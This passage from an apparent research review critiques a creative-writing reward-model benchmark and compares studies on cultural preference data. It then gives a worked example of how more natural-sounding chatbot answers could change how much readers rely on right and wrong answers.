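CARB's unsuitable answers contain inaccuracies, and reward models may be much better at spotting these than at judging style. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the instructions, and avoided pairs that differed greatly in length. Eleven experts then scored the texts for qualities such as originality and style. The seven who judged the Chinese texts were native Mandarin speakers.

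Standard reward models, which give each text a single score, agreed with the experts' preference only 52.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This suggests that such models have learned a lot about mistakes but little about taste. Whether to hedge or apologize is often also a matter of taste, because two equally accurate answers can differ only in how they address the reader. A reward model might therefore apply only a crude rule in these cases, like the general penalty on hedges.

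The average comes from only four models, one of which was built for mathematics. The paper reports nearly identical English results for two of them in each genre, which may be a copying error. The best model agreed with the experts on 62.6 percent of the English pairs, clearly better than chance, so "near chance" fairly describes the average but not every standard reward model.

Reward models that write out their reasoning before judging did better. One reached 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese. The paper presents 81.8 percent as the result for this type of model, but the average across the three models and two languages was about 65 percent, and one model scored only 50.3 percent in Chinese. General chatbots acting as judges averaged 53.9 percent, and those with special reasoning abilities did no better than the rest. Reasoning before judging may help, as Think-as-Locals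 suggests, but it seems to need the right training.

This benchmark also provides little evidence about differences between cultures. The experts spent eight hours learning a shared scoring guide, and a bilingual team checked that they applied the same standards in both languages. This makes the labels more consistent, but it could remove differences in taste between Chinese and English readers. Ying and colleagues also gave the two groups different texts, so their results can't show whether the groups have different preferences.

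### Better predictions and reliance

None of these five studies measured whether anyone relied on AI more wisely. They also differ in where the preferences came from and who or what judged the results:

| Study | Source of the preferences | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Americans and Germans | GPT-4o-mini's scores |
| SCPO | PRISM participants in seven countries | Stored choices and national survey answers |
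| CRISP | GPT-5.6 Sol, applying written norms | GPT-5.6 Sol's scores and a separate benchmark |
| Think-as-Locals | Mostly AI-written answers with stored labels | Stored labels |
| Ying and colleagues | Trained experts, including native Mandarin speakers | The experts' stored labels |

Predicting raters' preferences more accurately doesn't necessarily help people judge when to rely on a chatbot, since raters may prefer answers that leave out useful warnings. Even a real improvement in manners could help or harm readers. Suppose a chatbot is right 70 percent of the time and readers act on 60 percent of its answers, whether right or wrong. After training on local ratings, it sounds more natural, and readers act on 80 percent. In every 100 answers, they now act on 56 right ones instead of 42, and on 24 wrong ones instead of 18. If acting on a right answer gains them one point and acting on a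 wrong one loses them one, their total rises from 24 to 32. If a wrong answer loses them nine points, their total falls from −120 to −160, even though the reward model's accuracy is the same in both cases.
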